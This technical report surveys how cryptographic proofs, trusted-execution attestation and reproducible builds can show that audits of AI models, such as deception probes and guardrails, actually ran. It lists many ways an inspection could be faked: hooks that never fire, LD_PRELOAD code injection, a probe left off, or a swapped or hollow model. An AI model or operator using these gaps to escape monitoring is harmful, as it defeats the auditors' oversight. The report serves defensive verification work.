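A proof system's version of a model often disagrees with the original. In Solberg's tests on ordinary text, Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B chose the same most likely token as the bfloat16 model at 86.3% of positions. FlashProve's version differed from the 16-bit model at 6.8% of positions on one set of texts and 9.4% on another. These differences often have little effect on answer quality. On two standard tests, Sable's versions of two Qwen3 models scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals.

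An honest company that serves the bfloat16 model will sometimes be unable to prove its reply, because the whole-number version would have chosen a different word. Song points out that these failures also leak information, because whether a proof fails depends on hidden activations. Even if only one reply in a million failed, someone who sent about a million requests could learn something about those activations.

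A company could avoid the mismatch by running the whole-number version for the audit and applying the probe to it. The proof would then describe the run exactly, but the auditor would have inspected a slightly different model from the one users get. Someone would still have to show that the probe works equally well on both.

FlashProve-Next, Song's own system, leaves the serving software in floating point. Hooks record the inputs and outputs of its operations, and the company commits to them after each reply. A random challenge then picks a sample of operations to prove. For each one, the proof recomputes the result from the recorded input and checks that the recorded output is within the error allowed by a published "rounding contract" for the hardware and software. For example, storing 1.4 in bfloat16 can change it by at most about 0.0055. Since every check starts from a recorded input,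 errors from earlier layers don't build up.

An honest company can still fail the check if its software makes larger errors than the contract allows. With the default settings of PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, 2,268 of 3,024 results from two kinds of matrix multiplication in Qwen3-0.6B exceeded the allowed error, by up to a factor of 31. A more precise setting fixed this. Together with another precision change, it reduced the engine's throughput by 1.2% to 2.7%. After the fix, Song found no false alarms among 392,928 checked operations on two small models.

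Proving a complete reply from Qwen3-0.6B, which has only 0.6 billion parameters, took 450 seconds on a GPU, or 570 seconds including preparation. That is about 103 times as long as producing the reply. Song therefore suggests that a company commit to every reply but prove at most 1% of them.

Checking only a sample weakens the guarantee. According to Song, a provider could by default skip just under half of the computation, or replace just under half of the generated tokens, and still be accepted. Reducing that allowance to a tenth would require 2,073 samples instead of 315 and make each proof take about 6.6 times as much work. The default is reasonable against a company that substitutes a cheaper model, because almost every operation would then be wrong. But a company trying to fake a clean audit needs to change only a few numbers. Song explicitly excludes such small changes by a company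 that runs the full computation. They are also hard to catch with the random paths of Anchuri and colleagues. A version for audits could always check the probe, but small changes in the layers below it would still be hard to detect.

### What a valid proof leaves open

With a full proof, an auditor no longer has to trust the chip maker, the company's engineers or the inference engine. If a chip with a defect or back door produced a wrong score, the company would have only a negligible chance of producing a valid proof of it. If the hook copied an activation from another conversation, the equations connecting the dialogue to the score would not hold.

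The equations themselves can be wrong. If the programmer who wrote them for Gemma 3 made the same mistake as the vLLM developers and limited every layer to recent text, the proofs would be valid for a faulty version of the model. An auditor also has to trust the program that checks the proofs. FlashProve's designers proved its protocol sound in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, but Solberg notes that they have only tested the programs that implement it.

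It also matters which details the proof covers. Liao and colleagues took an ordinary proof for a small model and attached it to a different request, and then to a different model's commitment. The proof remained valid both times because it covered neither the request nor the commitment. Their own system rejected both changes.

Even a proof tied to the right commitment doesn't show that the committed model is the one the company sells. Song cites an attack called Hollow-LLM, in which a network appears large but most of its weights do almost nothing, so it takes little computation to run. A company could commit to such a model, or to one that behaves better than the model it sells, and produce valid proofs about it. The auditor would need further evidence, such as the challenges that South and colleagues propose, to link the committed model to the one that answers users.

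A company can also generate a proof long after the interpretability tool should have run. Song says the guarantee in FlashProve-Next shows that the company has a valid record of the computation, whichever machine produced it. The company could therefore leave its deception probe off for a month and generate the scores and proofs when the auditor arrives. Like a rerun, a proof also provides no information about runs that the company never declared.

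Computational overhead is still the main obstacle to using proofs on live traffic. Attestation requires trust in the chip maker, but Song cites measurements on an H100 in which running a model in a trusted execution environment (TEE) reduced throughput by only 3% to 15%.

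## How a chip attests to the software it runs

An auditor who relies on attestation compares the processor's signed statement of what it loaded with the software that both sides agreed to run.

### From a fused secret to a signed report

Suppose the AI company and the auditor agree to run the 371 dialogues on a rented server. The company doesn't want anyone to copy its weights, and the auditor wants to be sure that the server runs the agreed probe. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar arrangement, in which a company and an evaluator test a model without the company revealing its weights or the evaluator revealing its test prompts.

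The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip at the factory. The chip derives a private signing key from them, and the manufacturer issues a certificate for the matching public key, so anyone can confirm that a signature came from a genuine chip. On AMD's processors, the key also depends on the version of the chip's firmware, the low-level software that controls it. AMD's certificate lists that version, which lets a verifier reject chips with outdated firmware.

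When the server starts, each piece of software hashes the next piece before handing over control. In a common arrangement, the hardware combines these hashes into a running value:

m₁ = H(0, H(firmware))

m₂ = H(m₁, H(operating system))

m₃ = H(m₂, H(inspection program))

Changing any of the three pieces changes m₃. Software can add to the running value but can't reset it, so a malicious operating system can't remove its own hash, which was added before it started.

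The auditor then sends the server a nonce, a random number used only once. Software on the server creates a fresh pair of encryption keys, and the processor signs a report that covers the measurement, the nonce and the new public key. The auditor checks the certificates and the signature, confirms that the nonce matches the one sent, and compares the measurement with the expected value.

Without the nonce, the company could send a report saved from an earlier, honest run. The public key guards against a server that runs other software and passes on a genuine report from somewhere else. That server wouldn't have the private key, so it couldn't decrypt anything the auditor sent.

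Neither side releases its secrets until the checks succeed. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a paper by the AI security firm Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the developer of Claude, describes how to do this for model weights. The company stores the weights in encrypted form and keeps the decryption key on a separate server. That server checks the attestation report and, if it passes, encrypts the decryption key with the public key in the report and sends it back, so only the measured software can decrypt the weights. The auditor can protect the dialogues in the same way.

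The key server must reject old versions of the software with known flaws, because an attacker could start one, break into it and take the weights. It should also reject a machine in debugging mode, which would let the operator watch or alter the program as it runs.

### Confidential virtual machines

Cloud providers usually rent out virtual machines, which are software imitations of a computer. A program called a hypervisor divides the physical machine among them, and it can normally read and change their memory. AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's TDX create confidential virtual machines, whose memory the processor encrypts and protects from the hypervisor. These can run ordinary software such as vLLM, whereas Intel's older SGX protected individual programs that developers had to write specially. The hypervisor can still switch off a confidential virtual machine, so attestation can't guarantee that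 an inspection will finish.

On an AMD chip, a built-in security processor hashes the virtual machine's initial contents and signs the report itself. On an Intel chip, the virtual machine can produce only a report that is valid on the same physical machine. A small Intel-signed program outside the virtual machine then converts it into one that outsiders can check. *Challenging the Boundaries of Confidential Computing for AI* (2025), a study of Intel's system on Google Cloud by the security firm CENSUS, found that the process generally worked as intended. The nonce usually goes in a 64-byte field of the Intel report that the virtual machine can fill with any data.

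### Extending the protection to a GPU

A large model runs mainly on GPUs, which are outside the processor's encrypted memory. Nvidia's confidential mode, available since its Hopper generation, gives the GPU its own fused key, certificates and attestation report. Software in the virtual machine compares the report with reference values that Nvidia publishes. The processor and GPU also agree on encryption keys, so that data can pass between them without the host reading it.

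The auditor then needs to know that both reports describe the same server. CENSUS had to link the two reports itself because Intel's combined service did not work on Google Cloud at the time. The team's client first obtained an Intel report that included a hash of the server's certificate. It then requested the GPU's result over a connection secured with that certificate, which showed that the result came through the attested virtual machine.

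CENSUS also found that the GPU's report covers the firmware on the GPU but not the driver, which runs in the virtual machine and controls the GPU. A malicious driver could interfere with the setup of the encrypted connection, so the processor's measurement has to include the driver. The measurement also has to account for the model and the probe, since the GPU's report doesn't identify them.

A model too large for one GPU has to pass data between several. Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025) notes that the direct links between Hopper GPUs are not encrypted, although Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation supports encrypting them.

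Outsiders can't check Nvidia's whole design, because much of it is secret. A team from IBM Research and Ohio State University reconstructed what they could of the H100's confidential mode in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez et al., 2025). They added monitoring code to Nvidia's open-source drivers, intercepted the activity of some closed-source components, and compared the results with Nvidia's patents. They traced the chain of certificates from the GPU's report back to Nvidia, found 64 measurement records in each report, and identified 44 keys that protect data between the CPU and GPU.

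They also tested how much of the GPU's control system remained visible to the host. In normal mode, 7.94% of the locations they read returned a nonzero value. In confidential mode, only 0.02% did, but that was still 1,042 locations, and Nvidia does not publicly document what all of them do.

The team identified six routes for data between the processor and the GPU. One route carries the driver's encrypted commands along with unencrypted markers that show which command comes next. A malicious host could change those markers to reorder, repeat or skip commands, which the team describes as a possible partial loss of integrity.

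The most important route for an inspection is CUDA, Nvidia's platform for running programs on its GPUs. It carries the model's weights, the users' data and the programs that process them. The team could not determine how well Nvidia protects this route, because the relevant software is closed-source. They could test only one GPU at a time, so their results don't cover a model spread across several GPUs.

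### Which source code a hash stands for

A matching measurement shows that the server loaded a particular program, but an auditor also needs to know what the program does. Reading the source code helps only if the measured program was compiled from that code. In 2020, attackers broke into a server that the software company SolarWinds used to compile its products and added malicious code to an update. The source code was unchanged, so reviewing it would not have revealed the attack.

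In a reproducible build, anyone who compiles the same source code gets an identical file. The auditor can compile the inspection program, calculate the expected measurement and compare it with the one in the report. If several people do this independently, one honest person is enough to expose a program that doesn't match its source.

Making a build reproducible can take a lot of work. *Attestable Builds* (Hugenroth, Lins and colleagues, 2025) explains that timestamps, folder names and file order can all change the result. Digital signatures added during the build can also change it, because they usually involve random numbers. Debian, a widely used version of Linux, took twelve years to produce its first fully reproducible system image. In its 2023 release, 2.0% of packages were still not reproducible.

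Hugenroth and colleagues propose running the compiler inside a TEE instead. The protected machine downloads the source code, records its hash and compiles it. The hardware then signs a certificate linking that hash to the finished program, and a copy is stored in a public log. The build runs in a sandbox, a restricted area within the machine, because the project's build scripts could otherwise tamper with the recorded hashes.

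| | Reproducible build | Attestable build |
|---|---|---|
| How an outsider checks it | Compile the code again and compare the files | Check the signed certificate |
| Access to the source code | Everyone who repeats the build needs it | It can stay private |
| Work for the developers | Remove everything that makes builds vary | Make small changes to the build setup |
| Whom the outsider must trust | At least one person who repeated the build, and their machine | The maker of the TEE hardware |

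In tests, the method added 42 seconds of startup time and made builds about 14% slower, or up to 68% slower with a stricter sandbox. It handled large projects such as the Linux kernel. Developers can combine the two methods by running a reproducible build on protected machines from several hardware makers. If the results match, an outsider needs to trust only one of the makers, without having to decide which.

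Attestable builds would suit an AI company that won't publish its inference engine. A reviewer whom both sides trust could read the engine's code and publish its hash, and the auditor could then confirm that the running program was built from that code. Neither method would expose a compiler that secretly adds malicious code to everything it compiles, because every build with that compiler would contain the same addition.

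Outsiders still cannot fully verify some of the lowest layers. CENSUS rebuilt the Intel program that signs the reports, but found no official way to rebuild the module that isolates the virtual machines. It could check the measurement of Google's startup firmware but not the source code, which Google had not released. Trask and colleagues accept that users have to trust the processor's maker for such low-level code, and require reproducible builds for everything above it.

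### What the measurement must cover

An inspection result depends on more than the main program. Anything that could change the result has to be part of the measured image, or the measured software has to hash it before use and include the hash in the evidence.

| Item | What someone could do unnoticed if it were left out |
|---|---|
| Model weights | Inspect a better-behaved model |
| Tokenizer | Convert the auditor's text into tokens for different words |
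| Prompt template (standard text around each dialogue) | Add a hidden instruction to be honest |
| Inference engine | Use a version that runs the model incorrectly, as vLLM once did with Gemma 3 |
| Engine flags | Cut off the end of long dialogues, or turn on CUDA graphs so that a Python hook never fires |
| Hook code | Copy every activation from one harmless conversation |
| Layer index | Read a layer where the probe does no better than chance |
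| Probe weights and bias | Set all the weights to zero, so that every dialogue scores −1 |
| Threshold | Set it higher than any score the probe will produce |
| Inputs | Replace the dialogues most likely to be flagged |
| Output format | Round 1.4 down to 1, which is not above the threshold |

*On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) suggests that attestation may be most likely to fail through gaps of this kind, because an attacker can exploit them without breaking any cryptography.

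A careless method of hashing the weights can also miss changes to the model. If it hashes each layer separately and ignores their order, a model with two layers swapped has the same hash as the original. If it hashes the weights before the engine compresses them, the hash doesn't depend on how the engine does so.

Meta's system for WhatsApp keeps separate public log entries for the model, the prompts, the compiled GPU programs and the thresholds for certain checks. The model and prompts stay private, so outsiders see only their hashes. Hashes like these could still help an auditor. If the inspection server and the servers that answer users all attest to the same weight hash, the auditor knows that they loaded the same model. This would help show that the inspected model is the deployed one, which a cryptographic proof does not establish.

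The dialogues and scores aren't in the server's memory at startup, so the boot measurement can't cover them. The inspection program could instead hash the nonce, settings, dialogues and scores together, and put the result in the part of the report reserved for the program's own data. The processor signs this hash without checking what it represents, so the auditor has to read the program's source code to know that the hashed scores came from the probe.

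### Gaps in WhatsApp's measurement

WhatsApp encrypts messages so that its owner, Meta, can't read them. To offer AI features such as summaries, Meta runs language models in confidential virtual machines, and the app checks the machines' attestation before sending any messages. Meta hired the security company Trail of Bits to examine the system before launch. The resulting report, *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing Security Assessment with Fix Review* (Hess, Hussain and colleagues, 2025), lists 28 problems, eight of high severity.

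Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) traces two of the problems to incomplete measurement. After taking the measurement, the system loaded a file of environment variables, which are settings that programs read when they start. An insider could have used one such variable, LD_PRELOAD, to make the system load malicious code. In an inspection run, that code could replace the function that copies activations, and the measurement would still match. Meta now restricts the characters these variables can contain and checks for dangerous variables such as LD_PRELOAD.

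The measurement also omitted the ACPI tables, which describe a machine's hardware to its operating system. A malicious hypervisor could have added a fake device to the tables, and the operating system would have given that device access to protected memory. An attacker could then have read users' messages or, during an inspection, changed a score. Meta fixed this with a startup program that checks the tables.

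The system also had problems in how it checked attestations. The app accepted the firmware version stated in the report without comparing it with AMD's certificate, although compromised firmware could report a false version. The reports had no nonce, so an attacker who broke into one machine and stole its keys could have impersonated it indefinitely. The servers that ran language models on GPUs did not verify Nvidia's attestation. Meta has since fixed the first two of these problems. According to its latest description of the system, each virtual machine checks the GPU's report at startup and shuts down if the check fails.

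Meta fully fixed 16 of the 28 problems before launch, partly fixed four, and left the other eight, which were less serious, unfixed. Hess and colleagues also found that outsiders could not rebuild the system's images from public source code, which makes it hard for them to check the system from end to end. The auditors did not test physical attacks or review the firmware and drivers from AMD and Nvidia.

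Trail of Bits believes that developers would have found many of the problems by deliberately testing what happens when components misbehave. An auditor could test an inspection system the same way by raising the threshold to 1.5, moving the hook to another layer or setting LD_PRELOAD, and confirming that the check fails each time. If the check still passes, the change affects something that the evidence doesn't cover.

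### What happens after startup

Even a complete measurement mainly describes what the machine loaded at startup. Trask and colleagues give the example of a server that allows remote login, where an administrator could wait for the processor to sign the report, then log in and change the code. An attacker who exploited a bug in the operating system could do the same. The probe could also be present in the image without ever running.

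System designers try to minimize the ways software can change after startup. Meta disables remote login on its production machines and removes nonessential services from the system image. The main application loads once, at startup, and operators have to restart the virtual machine to change it. Some channels have to stay open, for example to update the list of withdrawn software, and each one needs its own checks.

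Another approach is to enforce the settings at startup. Gloria Z describes a system from Tinfoil, a provider of private AI services, whose measurement covers a configuration file and a small startup program. The startup program runs first, applies the settings in the file, obtains the GPU's attestation and adds the results to the evidence. For an inspection, the file could specify the model, layer, probe and threshold, and the startup program could refuse to continue if any of them differed.

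Hess and colleagues found that Meta stored its models as pickle files, a Python format that can run code when a program opens it. Meta has since switched to a format that contains only data. Researchers often save probes as pickle files too, so an auditor should ask for a probe's weights as plain numbers.

To show that the probe ran, the inspection program could sign its results with a key that exists only inside the virtual machine. The auditor could then read the program's source code to check that it signs a score only after running the probe. This wouldn't rule out an attack through an unknown bug, but an attacker would have to find one that works on a small system with no remote login.

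### Anthropic's confidential inference design

Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* describes how, in 2025, the company was applying the general principles from its paper with Pattern Labs to protect Claude's weights and users' data. Most of the software that runs the model is untrusted and handles only encrypted data. A small program called the loader runs in a separate virtual machine, where it decrypts the data, sends it to the GPU or other AI chip, and encrypts the results.

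The loader runs only programs signed by Anthropic's build server, which confirms that several engineers have reviewed the code. A security chip measures the loader's startup, and a key server checks the result before it releases any decryption keys. Because the loader is small and rarely depends on how a particular model works, engineers can change the rest of the system often without weakening this protection.

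The design keeps data secret, but the right data must also reach the probe for an inspection to work. The untrusted software could send the loader the wrong dialogue, or attach one dialogue's score to another, without decrypting anything. To prevent this, Anthropic would have to move the hook, the probe and the code that matches activations to requests into the trusted part. The loader would also need to report exactly which program ran, because the signature rule would show an outside auditor only that Anthropic had approved the program.

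Anthropic presents the design as early research. Not all AI chips fully support confidential computing, and the company says it will rely on its cloud providers to secure the hypervisor and data centers until it can close that gap. The paper with Pattern Labs mentions interpretability research as another possible use of confidential computing but does not cover that use.

Two of Anthropic's ideas for future versions could make inspections harder to avoid. The first is to require a safety classifier's signature before the model can run, and the loader could require a probe's signature too. The second is to let outside parties validate the trusted code and manage their own key servers. An auditor with its own server could withhold the decryption key from any machine that had not loaded the agreed probe, but this would work only for copies of the weights that the company could not decrypt another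 way.

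## Trials of attested evaluations, monitors and white-box audits

Since 2024, several teams have used attestation to run tests and monitors on language models. Most trials used ordinary test questions or filters on a model's text. In the trial closest to the running example, a think tank attached an interpretability tool to a very large model inside protected hardware.

### An attested benchmark without a GPU

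The system in *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) is designed to let users confirm that the model answering them is the one that passed an audit. The auditor sends encrypted test code and questions to a trusted execution environment (TEE), and the company sends the model's encrypted weights. The TEE runs the test in a sandbox so that neither side's files can tamper with the program that produces the evidence. It then releases a single overall score and signs a statement linking that score to hashes of the model, the code and the questions. The statement goes into a transparency log, a public record that nobody can alter or shorten unnoticed.

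Later, a user connects to a second TEE that runs the model for the public. This TEE looks up the statement in the log, hashes the model it has loaded, and stops if the hashes differ. Each reply carries a signature covering the prompt, the reply, the model's hash and the audit score. This links the audited model to the one offered to the public, at least for users who check the signature.

The team built a prototype on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves. These can't use a GPU, so the team ran Llama 3.1 8B on four CPU cores and compressed its weights to 4 bits to save memory. They gave the model 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks, including MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. For comparison, they ran the same compressed model outside the enclave and a 16-bit version on a GPU.

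| Setup | Tokens per second | Cost per 100,000 tokens | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave, 4 cores, 4-bit model | 1.84 | $5.80 | 51.4% |
| No enclave, 4 cores, 4-bit model | 2.04 | $2.61 | 52.6% |
| No enclave, 8 cores, 4-bit model | 3.54 | $3.01 | 48.6% |
| GPU, 16-bit model | 202 | $0.12 | 58.9% |

The GPU was about 110 times as fast as the enclave, but the enclave caused very little of that difference. The same four-core setup was only about 11% faster without the enclave. The enclave also had no clear effect on accuracy. Schnabl and colleagues attribute the differences in accuracy between the three compressed runs to random choices of token. They attribute the gap between those runs and the GPU to compression and a shorter context. The enclave roughly doubled the cost because it needed a larger machine. The paper's headline figure of 21.7 times the cost of a GPU is for the four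 cores without an enclave. At the table's prices, the enclave cost about 48 times as much as the GPU.

If the enclave read text no faster than it generated it, processing 371 dialogues of 512 tokens each would take about 29 hours, compared with 16 minutes on the GPU. The team expects a version that runs on GPUs with confidential computing to cut the overhead to as little as fivefold.

Compression also weakens the evidence. When a model is too large for the audit TEE, the company can compress it inside another TEE, which signs a statement that the small model came from the large one. The company then has the small model audited and serves the large one. The signed statement doesn't show that the two models behave alike. This is a particular problem for probes, because compression changes the activations they read.

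Users of the prototype also have to trust Amazon, which makes the protected hardware and runs the data center. Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating the audit on hardware from several makers, so that each user can choose which attestation to trust. This would make a false result harder to produce, but an attacker could then steal the weights by breaking the protection on any one maker's hardware.

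### From GPT-2 to Gemini

Schnabl and colleagues acted as both auditor and company in their experiment. OpenMined, a nonprofit, has run tests involving two real organizations. It develops PySyft, a software library that lets one organization run approved code on another's private data.

*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes a 2024 pilot with Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute. GPT-2, an old public model, stood in for Anthropic's model, and five rows of a public biology dataset stood in for the government's confidential questions. A researcher wrote the evaluation code using mock versions of both. Staff from the two organizations then reviewed and signed the code, and a secure enclave with an Nvidia H100 GPU in Microsoft's cloud ran it on GPT-2 and the five rows. The enclave sent the results to the researcher and shut down.

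The pilot showed that two organizations could agree on a computation and enforce the agreement. A company with a secret model would probably insist on hiding the model's architecture from the evaluator, which the pilot did not do. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) also lists two protections that OpenMined could add, one to stop a company from deleting a model's logs and one to stop it from swapping the audited model for another.

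In August 2026, Google announced a pilot in which the model's weights and the test prompts were both real secrets. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) uses "double-blind" to mean that the company can't see the test prompts and the evaluator can't see the model's weights. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which Google has not released for download, on safety prompts from MLCommons, an industry consortium that develops benchmarks. The prompts came from a reserve that no model had processed, and covered hazards such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. The Singapore AI Safety Institute ran a separate test with its own prompts about harmful content in Singapore.

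Both tests ran in Google's cloud. The AVERI test used a machine with Intel's memory encryption and one H100 GPU. According to MINT's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), only AVERI decrypted and graded the results of its run. Trask and colleagues describe the system in a technical report but do not publish any scores.

Google mainly wanted to keep the prompts from leaking into the training of later models. Hiding the prompts also makes cheating harder, because a company's staff can't pick out planted dialogues they never see, though the software inside the enclave still could.

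That software was the pilot's weakest point. Ideally, each side would read all the code before approving it, but a company's inference code may contain trade secrets. PySyft's developers therefore let either side hide parts of its code. The enclave checks that the hidden parts call only functions from an approved list, such as ordinary tensor operations that can't send data over a network, so the evaluator knows the hidden code can't leak the prompts.

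However, the approved list restricts where data can go, not what the code calculates. Hidden code that uses only addition and multiplication could still multiply every activation by zero before a probe reads it. This kind of redaction therefore protects secrets much better than it shows that a test ran correctly.

The Gemini pilot achieved less. AVERI could not inspect some of the code, and the enclave could not check that code against the approved list, because Google's software for running the model uses proprietary components. Rebuilding it from open-source ones was too much work for the project. Google told AVERI about the problem, and AVERI accepted the arrangement.

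Trask and colleagues acknowledge two further gaps. Nobody outside Google can reproduce the build of the enclave's operating system, because each build requires Google's private signing keys. Google does publish the operating system's source code and expected measurements, and outsiders have validated the build process. The pilot also relied on Google's own services to sign and verify the attestation report.

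These gaps matter more because Google had several roles. Trask and colleagues argue that an enclave is trustworthy if the cloud provider and the chip maker are unlikely to collude against the user. That is a reasonable assumption when the cloud provider has no interest in the result. Here, Google was the cloud provider, but it also owned the model, supplied code that nobody outside could read, and verified the attestation. There is no sign that Google misused this position, and the arrangement still protects the prompts well against accidental leaks, but it is much weaker protection against a company that wanted to fake a result. An auditor could improve it considerably by using another company's cloud and verifying the attestation report independently.

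### Monitors that run on every request

A guardrail is a filter that checks an AI agent's messages or actions and blocks unsafe ones. It has to run on every request, so users need evidence about each reply. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for people who use an agent over the internet and can't see whether its developer runs the guardrail it advertises.

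The developer places a public guardrail in an Amazon enclave, along with a wrapper program that all the agent's messages pass through. The attestation measures both. The agent loads afterwards and remains private. For each reply, the enclave can sign a statement containing the measurement and a hash of the user's message and the reply. The user can check the statement offline in about 5 milliseconds.

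The team tried to cheat by changing the guardrail's code, a byte of the signed statement, or the reply. The check rejected all 210 attempts. Running in the enclave made the guardrails and the agent 25% to 38% slower, and signing a statement took another tenth of a second. The enclave also needed a machine that cost 19 cents an hour, 18.5 times as much as the small one that would otherwise have been enough.

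In the tests, the content filter was Llama Guard 3, a language model that classifies messages as safe or unsafe. It ran outside the enclave, as did the agent's own model, GPT-5.1. The guardrail sent each message to a commercial service and acted on the answer. The attestation therefore shows that the enclave requested a classification, but not that Llama Guard 3 produced it. A company could attest to a deception probe in the same way, with the model outside the enclave. The enclave would then correctly compare a score with a threshold, but nobody could tell where the activation came from.

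Llama Guard 3 also missed 46% of the unsafe messages in the team's test. Jin, Duan and colleagues warn against advertising their system as proof of safety, both because of these misses and because a dishonest developer can deliberately defeat a public guardrail. The guardrail would then run exactly as attested but approve something it should have blocked. They recommend that users ask for guardrails that researchers have tested extensively, and that the private agent be loaded only as text instructions, since an agent that could execute its own code in the enclave might bypass the guardrail.

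In *KNOX*, Duddu, Caulfield and He (2026) run the models themselves in protected hardware, using Intel processors and an H100 GPU. When a user gives an agent a task, their system produces an attested list of the actions the task should require, the system operations it may use, and the regulations that apply. A monitor compares each action with the list and blocks anything that doesn't match. It records every action and verdict in a chain of hashes that several regulators can check independently. The attestations added less than 1% to the running time.

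Checking an action against a list is simple, but deciding whether it complies with a privacy law takes judgment, so the system uses a language model for that. The record can prove that this model approved an action, but a regulator would still have to decide whether the approval was correct. Duddu and colleagues also assume that the agent uses standard models from trusted public sources, which an auditor inspecting a company's own model can't assume.

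### A white-box audit of GLM-5.1

None of these systems reads a model's activations, but a design by Pour Demain, an AI policy think tank in Brussels, does. It builds on the work of Tlaie and Farrell. McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026) describe the design and report measurements from a test of it in *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights*. They write for Tinfoil, which supplied the platform for the test and sells it, so the company has an interest in the outcome.

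In the design, the company brings its weights and inference software to the enclave, and the auditor brings a dataset and the code to run on it. The auditor can use four kinds of white-box analysis:

- copying out activations, as a probe requires
- steering the model by changing its activations
- recording which "experts" handle each token, in models that send different tokens to different subnetworks
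- calculating gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to small changes in each part of the input

The weights never leave the enclave, and separate controls restrict and monitor what the auditor takes out. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* describes a very similar architecture, with a standard interface for the analyses and three ways of dividing trust between the parties. It considers the underlying confidential computing ready for production, but the interface is a design that still has to be built and tested.

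The controls on what leaves the enclave can conflict with the need to check the result. A company has good reason to let the auditor take away 371 scores but no activations, because enough activations could reveal something about how the model works. But an auditor who receives only a score of −0.7 can't recompute it or notice that it came from the wrong conversation. To solve this, the enclave could keep the activations encrypted and release a hash of them. If a score looked wrong, the company and the auditor could later decrypt the activations inside another enclave.

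For the test, Pour Demain ran GLM-5.1, an open-weight model with about 744 billion parameters, on eight of Nvidia's H200 GPUs. Pour Demain used *vLLM-lens*, the plugin described earlier, which can work with a model spread across several chips. McCann-Sayles and Verma report that Nvidia's confidential mode increased the running time by 33% to 38% with the plugin's hooks attached. The mode usually adds 5% to 7%.

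The difference comes from how the CPU controls the GPU. Generating one token takes hundreds of GPU operations, and the CPU normally starts each one separately. A CUDA graph records the whole sequence so that vLLM can replay it with a single command per token. Python hooks don't fire during a replay, so the plugin turns CUDA graphs off, and the CPU goes back to sending hundreds of commands per token.

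In confidential mode, the GPU still calculates at full speed, but its link to the processor is slower because of encryption. With a recording, the system pays this cost about once per token. Without one, it pays for every command. McCann-Sayles and Verma compared three setups to confirm that this was the cause:

| Setup | Time without confidential mode | Time with confidential mode | Increase | Increase for GLM-5.1 |
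|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary vLLM, recording on | 0.445 s | 0.494 s | 11.1% | 6.7% |
| Ordinary vLLM, recording off | 1.589 s | 2.114 s | 33.1% | Not reported |
| vLLM-lens, recording off | 1.567 s | 2.168 s | 38.3% | 33.4% |

The times seem to come from a second, unnamed model, so the figure for GLM-5.1 is probably 33.4%. Turning recording off caused a 33.1% increase even with no hooks attached, so the hooks added little.

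These percentages understate the slowdown a company would see, because they compare two runs that are both already slow. Ordinary vLLM without confidential mode took 0.445 seconds, while the same work with the plugin in confidential mode took 2.168 seconds, nearly five times as long. Most of that increase comes from turning recording off, which slows the model on any machine. An auditor with 371 dialogues could easily accept the delay, but a company that wanted to run a probe on all its traffic probably couldn't.

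### Hooks that never fire

The conflict between hooks and recordings is also a risk to execution integrity. Suppose the company writes its own hook, installs it correctly and leaves recording on. The attestation report shows that the approved hook was loaded, and the signature is valid, but the hook doesn't run during replays. If the inspection program starts each dialogue's score at 0 and updates it when an activation arrives, the scores will stay at 0, below the threshold of 1. The enclave will then sign a report that the probe flagged none of the 371 dialogues.

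If the measurement includes vLLM's settings, an auditor can detect this mistake, but only by knowing which setting is correct. Checking that the hook has fired is not enough either, because vLLM has to run the ordinary code once to make a recording, and the hook could fire then, before any of the auditor's dialogues arrive.

A better check is to compare the number of activations the program receives with the number expected. If a dialogue has 500 tokens and the probe reads one layer, the program should receive 500 activations. It could include both numbers in the signed result and withhold the score if they differ. Planted positives would also expose a hook that captures nothing, since the probe would miss all of them.

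The plugin avoids the problem by turning recording off completely. McCann-Sayles and Verma suggest a faster version that would turn it off only for the layers with hooks. That would recover much of the lost speed but bring back the risk. If someone moved a hook from layer 14 to layer 20 and forgot to update the list of unrecorded layers, the hook would stop firing, and the count of activations would be essential for detecting the failure.

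### What the GLM-5.1 test left open

McCann-Sayles and Verma report how long the runs took, but not whether the activations were correct. The weights of GLM-5.1 are public, so anyone with enough GPUs could check this by running the same prompts outside the enclave and comparing the activations, allowing for small rounding differences.

Public weights also made the test easier than a real audit would be. No company had secrets at stake, so the test provides little evidence about whether a company would accept the controls on what leaves the enclave. McCann-Sayles and Verma say that auditors would know they were testing the correct weights, but this still requires linking the attested hash to the model that serves customers.

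The hardware left another gap. The H200 belongs to Nvidia's Hopper generation, and Meta has noted that the direct links between Hopper GPUs lack encryption. Someone able to tap those links could have read any activations that passed over them between the eight chips. Larger models would need more than one server. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), published by the research organization FAR.AI, describes current confidential computing as generally impractical for the most powerful models, whose weights take up several terabytes.

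### An auditor in a box

Some of what an auditor needs to know is in a company's records, not its model. For example, an auditor might want to check whether the company's log contains a probe score for every dialogue, but the company may not want to show outsiders the log. A 2026 proposal called "auditor in a box" would have a language model read the records inside a TEE and report only the answer.

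The two sides first agree on and sign a plan that lists the records to submit, the questions for the model, any ordinary code to run, and what the TEE may release. The company then sends encrypted records that only the TEE can read. The output can be as small as a yes or a no, which limits how much the company could reveal even if the model misbehaved. The model has open weights so that both sides can examine it beforehand. A working prototype runs example plans in a confidential virtual machine.

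Attestation can show that the approved model received the approved questions, but not that its answers are correct. The proposal therefore includes an appeals process. If the model wrongly reports that a score is missing, the company can submit further evidence, which the model processes in the same protected setting. A public ledger records every appeal, so repeated attempts to get a better answer would be visible. A disadvantage of open weights is that a dishonest company can study the model's weaknesses on its own computers before it submits anything.

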